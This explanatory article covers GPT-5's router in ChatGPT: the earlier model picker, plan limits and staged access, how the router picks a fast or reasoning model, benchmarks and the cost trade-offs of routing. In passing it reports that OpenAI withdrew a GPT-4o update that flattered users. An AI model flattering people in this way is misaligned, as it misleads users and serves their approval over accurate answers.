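# GPT-5's model router and default access to reasoning in ChatGPT

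## How ChatGPT users reached reasoning models before GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it became the default for all signed-in ChatGPT users, free and paid. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them each time a user sends a message.

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose a model from a menu, and the models available to them depended on their subscription. Alongside the Free plan, OpenAI sold Plus for $20 a month and Pro for $200, as well as Team, Enterprise and Edu plans for organisations. OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in its *ChatGPT release notes* for September 2025, so even a modest change to the default affects many people. How much GPT-5 changed for each user depends on what they already had access to.

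### Fast models and reasoning models

The models behind ChatGPT write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A fast model starts with the answer, while a reasoning model first writes a long working text in which it splits the problem into parts and tries more than one approach. In its developer guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI calls the tokens in this text reasoning tokens. Developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, the API, cannot see these tokens but pay for them as output.

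OpenAI previewed the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, to make the model's working text, or "chain of thought", more productive. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about the training, and that observers suspected o1 had been trained on human-written, step-by-step examples.

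Reasoning models give better answers when they work longer on a question, but the extra computation costs money, which makes them awkward to offer to everyone. OpenAI (2025) announced o3-mini, a small reasoning model that developers could set to low, medium or high effort. In competition mathematics, the same model roughly matched the older o1-mini at low effort and matched the full o1 at medium effort. At high effort it beat both, scoring 83.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students.

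In a worked example from the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens before a 300-token answer, and the developer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. At the same price per token, a 300-token answer from a fast model would cost one eleventh as much. ChatGPT users pay a flat fee or nothing, so OpenAI bears the extra cost of their reasoning tokens.

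Users had to wait longer for reasoning models to respond. OpenAI measured an average response time of 7.7 seconds for o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) said the larger o3 produced detailed answers "typically in under a minute". In *OpenAI Model Differentiation 101*, a mid-2025 guide for confused users, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that o3 took a minute or two and warned that o3-pro, the version that reasons longest, often took more than fifteen minutes.

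The slower model is not always the better choice. Mowshowitz recommended GPT-4o, a fast model, for simple questions and casual chat, and he considered o3 the most likely of the models to make things up. A person or program choosing a model for a message has to predict whether the extra reasoning will be worth the wait.

### The model picker in mid-2025

By the summer of 2025, Pro subscribers could choose from eight models in a menu called the model picker. Together, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Mowshowitz's guide cover what each model was for and who could select it.

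| Model | Reasons before answering? | Main use | Who could select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | Everyday chat, quick questions, images | Everyone; the default, with a usage limit on the Free plan |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Coding, following exact instructions | Plus, Pro and Team from 14 May 2025; Enterprise and Edu later |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | Quick, light tasks | Paid plans; on the Free plan it took over when the GPT-4o limit ran out |
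| GPT-4.5 | No, though large and slow | Writing and creative work | Pro from 27 February 2025, other paid plans afterwards |
| o4-mini | Yes | Quicker, cheaper reasoning, above all in maths and coding | Paid plans from the menu; Free users through a separate button |
| o4-mini-high | Yes | The same, with more reasoning per answer | Paid plans |
| o3 | Yes | Hard questions with several steps, coding, analysis of charts and images | Plus, Pro and Team from 16 April 2025; Enterprise and Edu a week later |
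| o3-pro | Yes | Questions where reliability matters more than speed | Pro and Team from 10 June 2025; Enterprise and Edu a week later |

The model names gave users little help in choosing between them. The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni", because the model handles images and sound as well as text, and is unrelated to the "o" in o3 or o4-mini. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4.5, and o3 gave better answers than o4-mini despite having a lower number. OpenAI evidently knew that customers were struggling. On 3 May it posted a guide explaining when to use each of the five main models, as Gülen (2025) reported in *New OpenAI guide helps users pick the right ChatGPT model*.

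Mowshowitz advised readers to use o3 for most questions and GPT-4o only for easy ones. ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default, so in his view, people who never opened the model menu were getting the weaker model for every question that required some thought.

Paying subscribers also faced limits, since OpenAI capped the reasoning models on every plan except Pro. In April 2025, the limits for Plus, Team and Enterprise were 50 messages a week with o3, 150 a day with o4-mini and 50 a day with o4-mini-high, according to a help page quoted in the forum thread *Limitations on the OpenAI o-series reasoning models on ChatGPT*. OpenAI soon doubled all three. Users who reached a limit saw a pop-up and could not select that model again until the period ended. Users could check the reset date but not how many messages they had left. Mowshowitz advised Plus subscribers to use o3 first, then o4-mini-high once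 they had used up their o3 messages, then o4-mini, and to save o3 messages only if they often ran out.

### What free users could already do

The Free plan had included a reasoning model for more than six months when GPT-5 arrived. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI let free users try o3-mini by selecting "Reason" in the message box or by regenerating a response. OpenAI said this was the first time free ChatGPT users had a reasoning model. On 16 April, it replaced o3-mini with o4-mini, and the button was now labeled "Think". OpenAI did not state a message limit for the Free plan in either announcement.

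Before GPT-5, free users could already reach a reasoning model by pressing a button, but fewer than 1% of them used one on a given day, according to a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Willison (2025). GPT-5 changed what happened to users who never pressed the button.

Besides changing the default, GPT-5 gave free users access, at least on paper, to the same full-size reasoning model as Plus subscribers. Previously, free users had only had the small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, while o3 required a paid plan. OpenAI announced that free and paid users would differ in how much they could use GPT-5, with only the top version, GPT-5 Pro, reserved for higher plans.

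### Forms of staged access

These buttons, caps and paywalls are all forms of staged access, which means giving a model to some people, in some amounts or for some uses, before giving it to everyone. A company can drop one of these limits while keeping the others.

- By date: some people get the model sooner, and the gap closes by itself. Enterprise and Edu customers waited a week for o3 and o4-mini.
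- By plan: the gap stays open until the user pays or the company changes its mind. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers alone, with a promise to extend it to the other paid plans.
- By amount of use: everyone on a plan has the model, but only for so many messages. Plus and Team users began with 30 messages a week to o1-preview, the early version of o1.
- By strength of model: everyone gets something, and better versions cost more. On the Free plan o3-mini ran at medium effort, and OpenAI kept the high setting for paying users.
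- By vetted purpose: people apply, and OpenAI decides according to who they are and what they mean to do. Safety testers applied for early access to o3-mini. A fuller case came in October 2026, when OpenAI invited university laboratories in the United States to apply for a free research plan, and made their use of GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences offering, subject to separate approval.

OpenAI released o1-preview to Plus and Team subscribers on 12 September 2024, with a weekly usage cap. Free users waited another four and a half months for a reasoning model. Some developers had to verify their organisations before they could use o3 through the API, a check that established who they were but not what they would use the model for.

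The limits on ChatGPT's 2025 model menu seem to have been meant mostly to save computing power, although OpenAI has long argued for releasing successive systems step by step so that society can adapt, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI had tested o3 and o4-mini for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement, and placed both below its "High" threshold in all three. Those results give no safety reason for allowing Plus subscribers a hundred o3 messages a week and free users none. When OpenAI restricted GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers in August 2025, it explained in its release notes that this was "due to GPUs", the chips that run the models. Even when a cap is meant to save chips, it also limits how many people use a new model in its first weeks.

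### The February 2025 roadmap

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it wrote in the release notes that it was working to have ChatGPT automatically choose the right model for each prompt.

Altman made this a public plan on 12 February 2025 in a post on X. "We hate the model picker as much as you do," he wrote, promising a return to "magic unified intelligence". OpenAI then had two lines of models, the GPT series and the o-series of reasoning models. Altman said GPT-4.5 would be the last model without a chain of thought. After it, OpenAI would merge the two lines into systems that could use all of ChatGPT's tools and "know when to think for a long time or not". GPT-5 would be such a system and would include o3, which would not be released separately. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*, reported that Altman gave the timing of the GPT-4.5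 and GPT-5 releases as "weeks/months".

OpenAI followed the schedule more closely than the rest of the plan. GPT-4.5 came out fifteen days later and GPT-5 after nearly six months. In between, OpenAI released o3 on its own after all and added GPT-4.1, another model without a chain of thought.

The post promised free users "unlimited chat access to GPT-5 at the standard intelligence setting", subject to limits against abuse. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI will offer free ChatGPT users unlimited access to GPT-5*, omitted the important qualification about the setting. Plus subscribers were to run GPT-5 at a higher level of intelligence, and Pro subscribers at a higher level still. Altman proposed to remove the model menu but keep separating the plans by model strength, now under a single product name. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, the Free plan had a usage limit instead of the promised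 unlimited access, and a smaller model took over once users reached it.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, read the announcement as an attempt to disguise a failure. In remarks that Nolan quoted, he called it a "positive spin on what looks like a major retreat", because making models bigger had not produced one good enough to be called GPT-5. Mowshowitz, who is much friendlier to the products, similarly says that scaling up GPT-4 had brought disappointing gains, and that OpenAI created the separate o-series after getting better results from reasoning. If they are right, the crowded model menu was a by-product of that shift, and combining the two lines was a sensible way to simplify it, even without a large gain in ability.

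In *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several users raised a more practical objection. They had learned which model suited which job and did not want a hidden mechanism to decide for them. A reply from OpenAI's side assured developers that they would keep o3 and detailed control through the API, but it made no such promise to people who used ChatGPT. One user warned that a system choosing among stronger and weaker models could give worse answers than GPT-4.5, especially to free users, and that nobody reading a complaint about "GPT-5" would know which model had produced the answer.

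## How the router chose between a fast and a reasoning model

Altman had promised a ChatGPT that could determine when to think for a long time, and in GPT-5 the router made that decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests, describes the router in one short paragraph, and outsiders have had to work out most of the rest.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in two mortgage offers and writes, "Which is cheaper over ten years? Think hard about this." The router assesses the message on four points before either model starts to answer.

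- Conversation type. OpenAI has not listed the types, but casual chat, coding and medical advice would be obvious candidates. To recognise them, the router presumably needs the earlier messages as well as the latest one.
- Complexity. In its training material for people who use ChatGPT at work, OpenAI says GPT-5 thinks harder about "complex, multi-variable questions", for example when it has to weigh trade-offs. The mortgage question is one of these.
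- Tool needs. Some answers require a web search or a calculation in code.
- Explicit intent. The words "think hard about this" ask for reasoning outright.

The router then sends the message to gpt-5-main, the fast model, or to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model. The mortgage question would very probably go to gpt-5-thinking. If the user replies "thanks, that helps", the router chooses again and can return the conversation to gpt-5-main. Once the user reaches the plan's usage limit, ChatGPT switches to smaller versions of the two models.

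Paying users could bypass the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking in the model picker. OpenAI told them that typing something like "think hard about this" would also ensure that the model reasoned. Free users had no picker at launch, so wording was their main way to influence the choice. According to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*, automatic switches to the reasoning model did not count towards weekly limits, so Plus subscribers only had to wait longer when the router chose reasoning.

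The system card matches each GPT-5 model with the older model it succeeded.

| Older model | Successor | How people reached the successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Through the router |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Through the router, the picker on paid plans, or the API |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | In ChatGPT, after the usage limit |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | In ChatGPT, after the usage limit, or through the API |
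| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | Through the API only |
| o3-pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | By selecting it, on the higher plans |

The last of these is gpt-5-thinking with more computation running in parallel. Mowshowitz had told users to choose between GPT-4o and o3 by hand, and the router mainly chose between the successors of those two models. Developers still made that choice themselves. Zitron pointed out in *How Does GPT-5 Work?* that OpenAI's API does not route messages and that the company does not sell access to its router.

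### What OpenAI has not published

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture of the models, the router and the whole system as undisclosed, along with the training methods and data. OpenAI has not published how hard a message must be for the router to send it to the reasoning model, or how often the router chooses the wrong model. The system card gives separate test results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but ChatGPT users got a mixture of the two in unknown proportions.

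The day after the launch, Altman admitted in an update that Willison (2025) reproduced that the router had broken down for part of launch day, and said OpenAI was changing "how the decision boundary works". In machine learning, a decision boundary is the line at which a classifier's output switches from one category to another. The router therefore probably gives each message some kind of score, and OpenAI can move the cut-off without changing either model.

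Other accounts of how the router works are guesses or rest on thin evidence. Zitron, a strong critic of OpenAI, cites an anonymous source at an infrastructure provider who said that routing made ChatGPT more expensive to run. Every request to a chatbot includes hidden instructions from the company. If these come first and never change, the provider can process them once and reuse the result. GPT-5's models have different instructions, and the router has to read the user's message before it can pick a model. According to the source, ChatGPT therefore has to process the instructions again at every turn, and can use double the tokens or more on a query. OpenAI has not confirmed this. It is also unclear why a router could not read the message separately and then attach it to the chosen model's stored instructions.

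Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Goldman he suspected that the router might send parts of one query to different models and combine the results, which would explain answers that contradict themselves (*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, 2025). He said he could not confirm this, and OpenAI describes the router as simply choosing between models.

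Separate components make it easier for OpenAI's engineers to find faults. Latent Space's *GPT-5's Router* lists three possible causes of a bad answer: the router chose the wrong model, the fast model made a mistake, or the reasoning model did. Engineers can test each part alone and improve one without changing the others. At launch, ChatGPT users could not tell these causes apart, as one forum user had feared. The Decoder reported that OpenAI soon added a label that at least showed which model had answered when users hovered over the Regenerate button.

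### What the router learned from

OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on "real signals", including when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and "measured correctness". It has not said how it collects or weighs them. The weaknesses described here are inferences from what such signals can record, and OpenAI may have corrected for some of them.

When a subscriber reads an answer from gpt-5-main and then selects GPT-5 Thinking, the switch is probably a sign to OpenAI that the router chose badly. But people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to switch, and some who do switch may just dislike the fast model's tone. Free users had no model picker at launch, so they could give almost no feedback this way. They may have given a little, since ITC.ua reported that the Free plan included one GPT-5 Thinking message a day.

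If most switches came from subscribers, the router was trained mostly on their choices, and they probably asked different questions from everyone else. This would create a distribution shift, meaning that the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in training. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) addresses a similar problem in routers for AI models that grade other models' answers. It trains the router to perform well across a range of possible mixes while keeping to a cost limit. In its experiments, this method beat the others when the data shifted. OpenAI has not said whether it does anything similar.

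Preference rates have a different weakness, because people can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Users may prefer a fast answer to a slightly better one that takes a minute, especially if they cannot tell which is right. OpenAI had seen how much approval and quality can differ earlier in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It acknowledged in its GPT-5 announcement that making a model less sycophantic can reduce user satisfaction. A router trained mainly on satisfaction could learn to send difficult questions to the fast model whenever users were unlikely to notice that model's errors.

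Measured correctness should counteract this if the measurements are good. For its factuality tests, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. Human checkers agreed with this grader on 75% of claims, and by OpenAI's own assessment of the disagreements, the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. In a footnote to the GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI also reported that the standard grader for another test, MultiChallenge, often scored answers wrongly, so the company replaced it with a reasoning model. It is not known whether OpenAI trained the router with either grader. Any automatic grader will probably work better on maths and code than on advice about a family quarrel, so correctness may have shaped routing most where answers are easiest to check.

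A rating or a switch also concerns only the answer that the user saw, while judging whether reasoning was worthwhile requires answers from both models. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a router by running a fast and a slow model on the same questions. It labels a question as needing the slow model only when the fast one fails and the slow one succeeds, and it discards questions that both get wrong. OpenAI could do the same with a sample of ChatGPT messages, but it would have to generate two answers to each.

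### How much better the reasoning model was

The system card allows a direct comparison on two tests. HealthBench Hard consists of difficult health conversations, and OpenAI marks the responses against criteria set by physicians. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, answered here without web access.

| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, score | 0.0% | 25.5% | 31.6% | 46.2% |
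| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Users who had always stayed on GPT-4o got better answers from the new fast model, gpt-5-main, especially on health questions. But gpt-5-main did worse than o3 on all of these measures, though only slightly on the last, so people who used to select o3 were likely to get a worse answer than before the upgrade when the router sent their question to gpt-5-main. The small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scored 40.3% on HealthBench Hard, well above the full-size fast model, so reasoning mattered more than model size for difficult medical questions.

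OpenAI's best-known accuracy figures compare gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking with different older models, so they don't measure the gap between the two. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, gpt-5-main's hallucination rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and gpt-5-thinking's was 65% lower than o3's. If o3 hallucinated a little more than twice as often as GPT-4o, the two new models would have the same rate, because 74% of GPT-4o's rate would equal 35% of o3's. Mowshowitz had considered o3 the model most likely to make things up, so its rate could be considerably higher than GPT-4o's.

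*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, compared GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with GPT-5-Chat, a version without reasoning that OpenAI offers through its API and that appears to be close to ChatGPT's fast model. The reasoning model scored 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and the chat model scored 5.7%. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the scores were 84.9% with reasoning and 73.7% without. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, the reasoning model scored 69.7% and the chat model 68.9%, but the reasoning model cost four times as much. Across the nine tests that both models took, it cost about six times as much.

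Using reasoning on a question that does not need it can make the answer worse. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested chatbots on eye charts, asking which way each symbol pointed. ChatGPT's fast mode got 97.0% right and took 70 seconds per trial, while thinking mode got 93.3% right and took 104 seconds. The times are rough because people measured them with stopwatches and included handling. In contrast, the accuracy of xAI's Grok rose from 64.1% in fast mode to 96.6% with thinking, while its time rose from 8 seconds to 85. A router cannot predict from the question alone whether reasoning will help, because that also depends on what its fast model can already do.

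### When reasoning is worth its cost

The research on routing suggests a general rule. Let *r* be the chance that the reasoning model gives a good answer, *f* the chance that the fast model does, and *V* the value of a good answer. *C* is the added computing cost, and *W* is the cost to the user of waiting. The router should choose reasoning when

*V* × (*r* − *f*) > *C* + *W*

For a SimpleQA question, *r* is 0.55 and *f* is 0.46. If the extra computation and the wait together cost three cents, reasoning is worthwhile only when *V*, the value of a correct answer, is more than about 33 cents. A correct answer may be worth less than that to someone settling a pub argument, but it is worth far more if a wrong date would spoil a legal filing. For a greeting, *r* and *f* are practically equal, so no value of *V* justifies the wait.

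Working routers use simplified versions of the rule. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router that learns to predict the gain from reasoning, based on the accuracy and token use of both modes. It turns reasoning on only when the predicted gain exceeds a set threshold or budget. In *LLMRank* (2025), a single adjustable number sets how heavily cost counts against quality, so the same router can prioritize performance, prioritize low cost, or balance the two. The balanced version came within 1.8% of the quality of an older GPT-4 model at nearly one twelfth of the cost.

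A router needs to estimate how much reasoning would improve an answer, which differs from how hard the question is. If both models would fail on a question, sending it to the slower one wastes time. *ThinkJev* (2026) found that this distinction mattered in an experiment with four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. One of its routers asked the model whether it could make a decision at a glance. This router was worse than a combined router at identifying the fast mode's mistakes, but it produced better results on the three larger models because it selected the decisions that thinking would correct. OpenAI names "complexity" as an input to GPT-5's router but has not said whether the router also estimates how much reasoning would help.

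Reasoning about a single question can cost very little. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested GPT-5 through the API on SimpleQA, first with minimal effort and then with thinking. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, with an average of 477 reasoning tokens per question. At the launch price of $10 per million output tokens, that is about half a cent per question, or a little over two cents per additional correct answer, though even half a cent per question is a serious expense at ChatGPT's scale. On FRAMES, a test of questions that require several facts, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9% at an even lower cost per additional correct answer, but hallucinations also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%. These results overstate the gap between the fast and reasoning models in ChatGPT, because a reasoning model held to minimal effort does much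 worse on SimpleQA than gpt-5-main, ChatGPT's fast model.

Users may also give up on long reasoning before it produces an answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) tested GPT-5 on 118 puzzles about shapes and space at four levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose up to the medium level, though by less each time. At high effort it fell to 52.5%, because GPT-5 ran past 15 minutes or hit the token limit on 28 puzzles, which counted as wrong. It got 68.9% of the remaining puzzles right, its best result, but those puzzles were generally easier.

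The rule also shows a conflict of interest, because OpenAI pays *C* while the user waits and receives most of *V*. A company that counted mainly its own costs would set a higher threshold for reasoning than its users would want. According to The Decoder, some users suspected OpenAI of doing this and thought the router was there to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they were right without knowing the router's threshold and error rates, since a hard question can end up with the fast model either because the threshold is strict or because the router misjudged the question.

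### A worked example

The figures here are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any router. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 questions are hard, so the fast model would get them wrong and the reasoning model would get them right. The other 900 are easy enough for the fast model. The router recognises 70% of the hard questions and mistakes 5% of the easy ones for hard.

The router therefore sends 115 questions to the reasoning model, 70 hard and 45 easy. The other 30 hard questions stay with the fast model and get wrong answers. Although the router correctly keeps 95% of the easy questions on the fast model, 39% of its calls to the reasoning model are unnecessary, because easy questions far outnumber hard ones.

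OpenAI could lower the threshold to send more hard questions to the reasoning model, or raise it to save money. The table assumes that a reasoning answer costs six times as much as a fast one, roughly the ratio that Li and colleagues found. The last column shows the added cost over using the fast model for everything, in units of one fast answer.

| Setting | Hard questions caught | Easy questions sent needlessly | Total sent to reasoning | Hard questions missed | Added cost |
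|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| High threshold | 50 | 9 | 59 | 50 | 295 |
| Middle threshold | 70 | 45 | 115 | 30 | 575 |
| Low threshold | 90 | 180 | 270 | 10 | 1,350 |
| Always reasoning | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Lowering the threshold from high to middle gets 20 more hard questions right, at 14 units each. The next 20 take about 39 units each, and the final ten take 365 each. If a correct answer to a hard question is worth 25 fast answers, the middle threshold is the best of the five settings. If it is worth 50, the low threshold is better. Reasoning about everything would not make sense at any plausible value for an everyday question, as long as the fast model can handle the other 900.

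The result depends heavily on how many questions are hard. If only 20 in 1,000 were hard, the same router would send 14 of them to the reasoning model along with 49 easy ones, so 78% of its calls to that model would be unnecessary. Proportions that low do occur. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with thinking on and off. Thinking corrected 38 answers, spoiled three and made no difference to the result on the other 996, raising the score from 95.5% to 98.8%. A perfect router would have turned thinking on for only 38 questions, even though the exam is designed to test reasoning.

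The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily users notice them. The 45 people with easy questions notice the wait and may complain, while many of the 30 with missed hard questions receive a fluent wrong answer and never find out. If OpenAI tuned its router using complaints and ratings, it would tend to receive more reports of needless waiting than of too little reasoning.

### How well routers work in practice

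Academic work on routers began about two years before GPT-5. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is a cascade: a cheap model answers first, a program scores the answer, and a more expensive model takes over if the score is too low. HybridLLM, from 2024, predicts how difficult a question is before any model answers it. RouteLLM, also from 2024, was trained on people's preferences between answers. It estimates the probability that people would prefer the stronger model's answer, and uses that model when the probability passes a threshold. As OpenAI describes it, GPT-5's router is closer to HybridLLM and RouteLLM than to a cascade, since it chooses before either model has written anything. This avoids the delay of a failed first attempt, but the router has no draft answer to evaluate when it chooses.

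Li and colleagues put these and seven other routers through the same tests. They had FrugalGPT, HybridLLM and RouteLLM choose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, a much cheaper Chinese model, and let other methods choose among up to 13 leading models. They compared each router with always using GPT-5. The best methods were up to 4% more accurate, or matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less money. Several did worse than GPT-5 alone, and the routers with only two models to choose from had particular trouble saving money without losing accuracy. ChatGPT's router also chose between two models. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5 alone, even though it could select GPT-5.

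In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers performed much like one another and about as well as using one fixed model for each subject. Li and colleagues suspect that much of the routers' benefit comes from distinguishing broad subjects, such as maths and code, and little from distinguishing individual questions. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, two of the best routers chose a model that answered correctly less than a quarter of the time. If GPT-5's router has the same weakness, it will tend to send hard questions that look like small talk to the fast model.

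No published benchmark seems to have measured the router inside ChatGPT. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) uses GPT-5 only as the large model in a pair with a small one from Meta. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5 among the 12 routers it tested on 8,400 questions, but it apparently tested the reasoning model alone, since its list of individual models gives gpt-5 the same score and the API does not route between models. GPT-5 answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, more than any other entry, at a cost of $14.02 per 1,000 questions.

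In the same results, GPT-5 cost $5.68 per 1,000 easy questions and $35.73 per 1,000 hard ones, so the reasoning model already cost less to run on easy questions without a router. This supports OpenAI's stated plan to merge the two models eventually. Some newer methods also drop the two-way choice. *R2-Router* (2026) predicts how good each model's answer would be at several levels of spending, and its method extends to setting a reasoning model's token limit. Routers without this ability needed four to five times the budget for the same quality. In one strategy in *HRBench* (2026), the model itself decides in a brief first pass whether to think fully, briefly or not at all. If that pass produces garbled output, the system defaults to full thinking.

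Microsoft's Azure Model Router, also a commercial product, resembles ChatGPT's router more closely because it chose only among OpenAI models, including the GPT-5 family. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it answered 68.1% of questions correctly, six percentage points below GPT-5, and cost $0.54 per 1,000 questions, about one twenty-sixth as much. Most of the loss was on harder questions. The Azure router scored 93.3% on easy questions against GPT-5's 95.1%, and 17.9% on hard ones against 27.5%. A company could reasonably accept this tradeoff for a free product, and most users with simple questions would not notice the difference.

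Many of the other routers made the opposite mistake. They used their strongest model so often that they saved little money, and one cost 378% as much as using its best model for everything while being no more accurate. Two did better, cutting costs by about 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy.

Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword 420 of the questions, swap in synonyms or add typing errors, then checked whether the routers still picked the same model. The commercial routers and several academic ones often picked a different one. The researchers had asked for extreme changes, so ordinary rephrasing should affect the choice less. Zitron noticed something similar in ChatGPT, which sometimes thought for a long time about a four-word question for no reason he could see.

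## How much reasoning each plan received and how many people used it

How much reasoning a person got depended on their plan as well as the router, because OpenAI gave each plan its own menu and message limits. It also depended on when they got GPT-5, which took days to reach some users and months to reach others.

### Who had GPT-5, and when

OpenAI announced GPT-5 as available to all users, but rolled it out gradually from 7 August 2025. That day, Altman wrote in a post that BGR reproduced that 20% of paid users had it. BGR's reporter, a Plus subscriber, had GPT-5 on his phone but not on the web or his iPad. The next day, in the update that Willison reproduced, Altman wrote that reaching everyone was "taking a bit longer". OpenAI warned that "full reasoning capabilities" might take a few days to reach the Free plan, so some free users probably had the new fast model before the reasoning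 model.

| Group | GPT-5 from | Access to reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 7 August, over several days | The router, plus one GPT-5 Thinking message a day |
| Plus | 7 August, over several days | The router, or choosing GPT-5 Thinking by hand |
| Pro and Team | 7 August, over several days | As for Plus, and also GPT-5 Pro, which runs more computation in parallel |
| Enterprise and Edu | The following week | The router, under generous or unlimited message allowances |
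| Go | 18 August, at first only in India | The router |
| Signed-out visitors | 22 October | None: they got GPT-5 Instant, the fast model |

OpenAI's announcement mentions GPT-5 Pro only for Pro subscribers, but its release notes also list it for Team. The table follows the release notes.

OpenAI launched Go, a cheaper plan, in India after GPT-5 came out. It cost ₹399 a month and offered everything in the Free plan with more messages. By the end of October, OpenAI sold Go in 98 countries.

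Signed-out visitors, who have been able to use ChatGPT since April 2024, waited nearly eleven weeks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports that these visitors were a minority of users but doesn't give their share.

Even signed-in users did not always get GPT-5. OpenAI told business customers that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular task, would keep their existing models for the first 60 days. In mid-September the company was still improving a version of its voice mode that ran on GPT-4o mini. "All users at once" is therefore a loose description of the launch, although most people who signed in and typed a question probably had GPT-5 within a week or two.

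### The launch limits

OpenAI published the initial message limits in a support document, and BGR listed them on launch day. Five days later, OpenAI raised the limits for Plus.

| Plan | GPT-5 messages at launch | GPT-5 Thinking, chosen by hand, at launch | From 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 every 5 hours | 1 a day | No increase |
| Plus | 80 every 3 hours | 200 a week | 160 GPT-5 messages every 3 hours and 3,000 Thinking messages a week |
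| Team | Unlimited | Unlimited | GPT-5 still unlimited, but 3,000 Thinking messages a week |
| Pro | Unlimited | Unlimited | Still unlimited |

"Unlimited" use excluded what OpenAI considered abuse, such as sharing an account or extracting data with a program. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models In Updated GPT-5* (2025) reported the new Team limit and called it a quirk, since Team customers otherwise had no cap.

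Before GPT-5, a Plus subscriber could send up to 2,900 reasoning messages a week across o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, according to the limits Android Authority listed. GPT-5 replaced all three models, and at launch Plus subscribers could manually request reasoning only 200 times a week, a cut of 93%. Counting only full-size reasoning models, the weekly allowance doubled, from 100 messages with o3 to 200 with GPT-5 Thinking. Subscribers mostly seem to have noticed the cut. Neowin published *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* the day after the launch.

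OpenAI said in its defence that routed reasoning did not count towards the cap. Eric Mitchell, an OpenAI researcher, told Reddit users that the company "definitely" intended Plus subscribers to have unlimited access to reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI's GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users*. This would not have reassured users who doubted that the router would recognise their hard questions.

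On 10 August Altman promised that all limits would soon be higher than before GPT-5. The new allowance of 3,000 Thinking messages a week was 100 more than the old total for three models, and all of it was for the full-size model. That is about 430 messages a day, which hardly anyone typing by hand would reach, so from 12 August the cap on manually selected reasoning no longer mattered to most Plus subscribers. OpenAI reserved the right to change the cap depending on usage.

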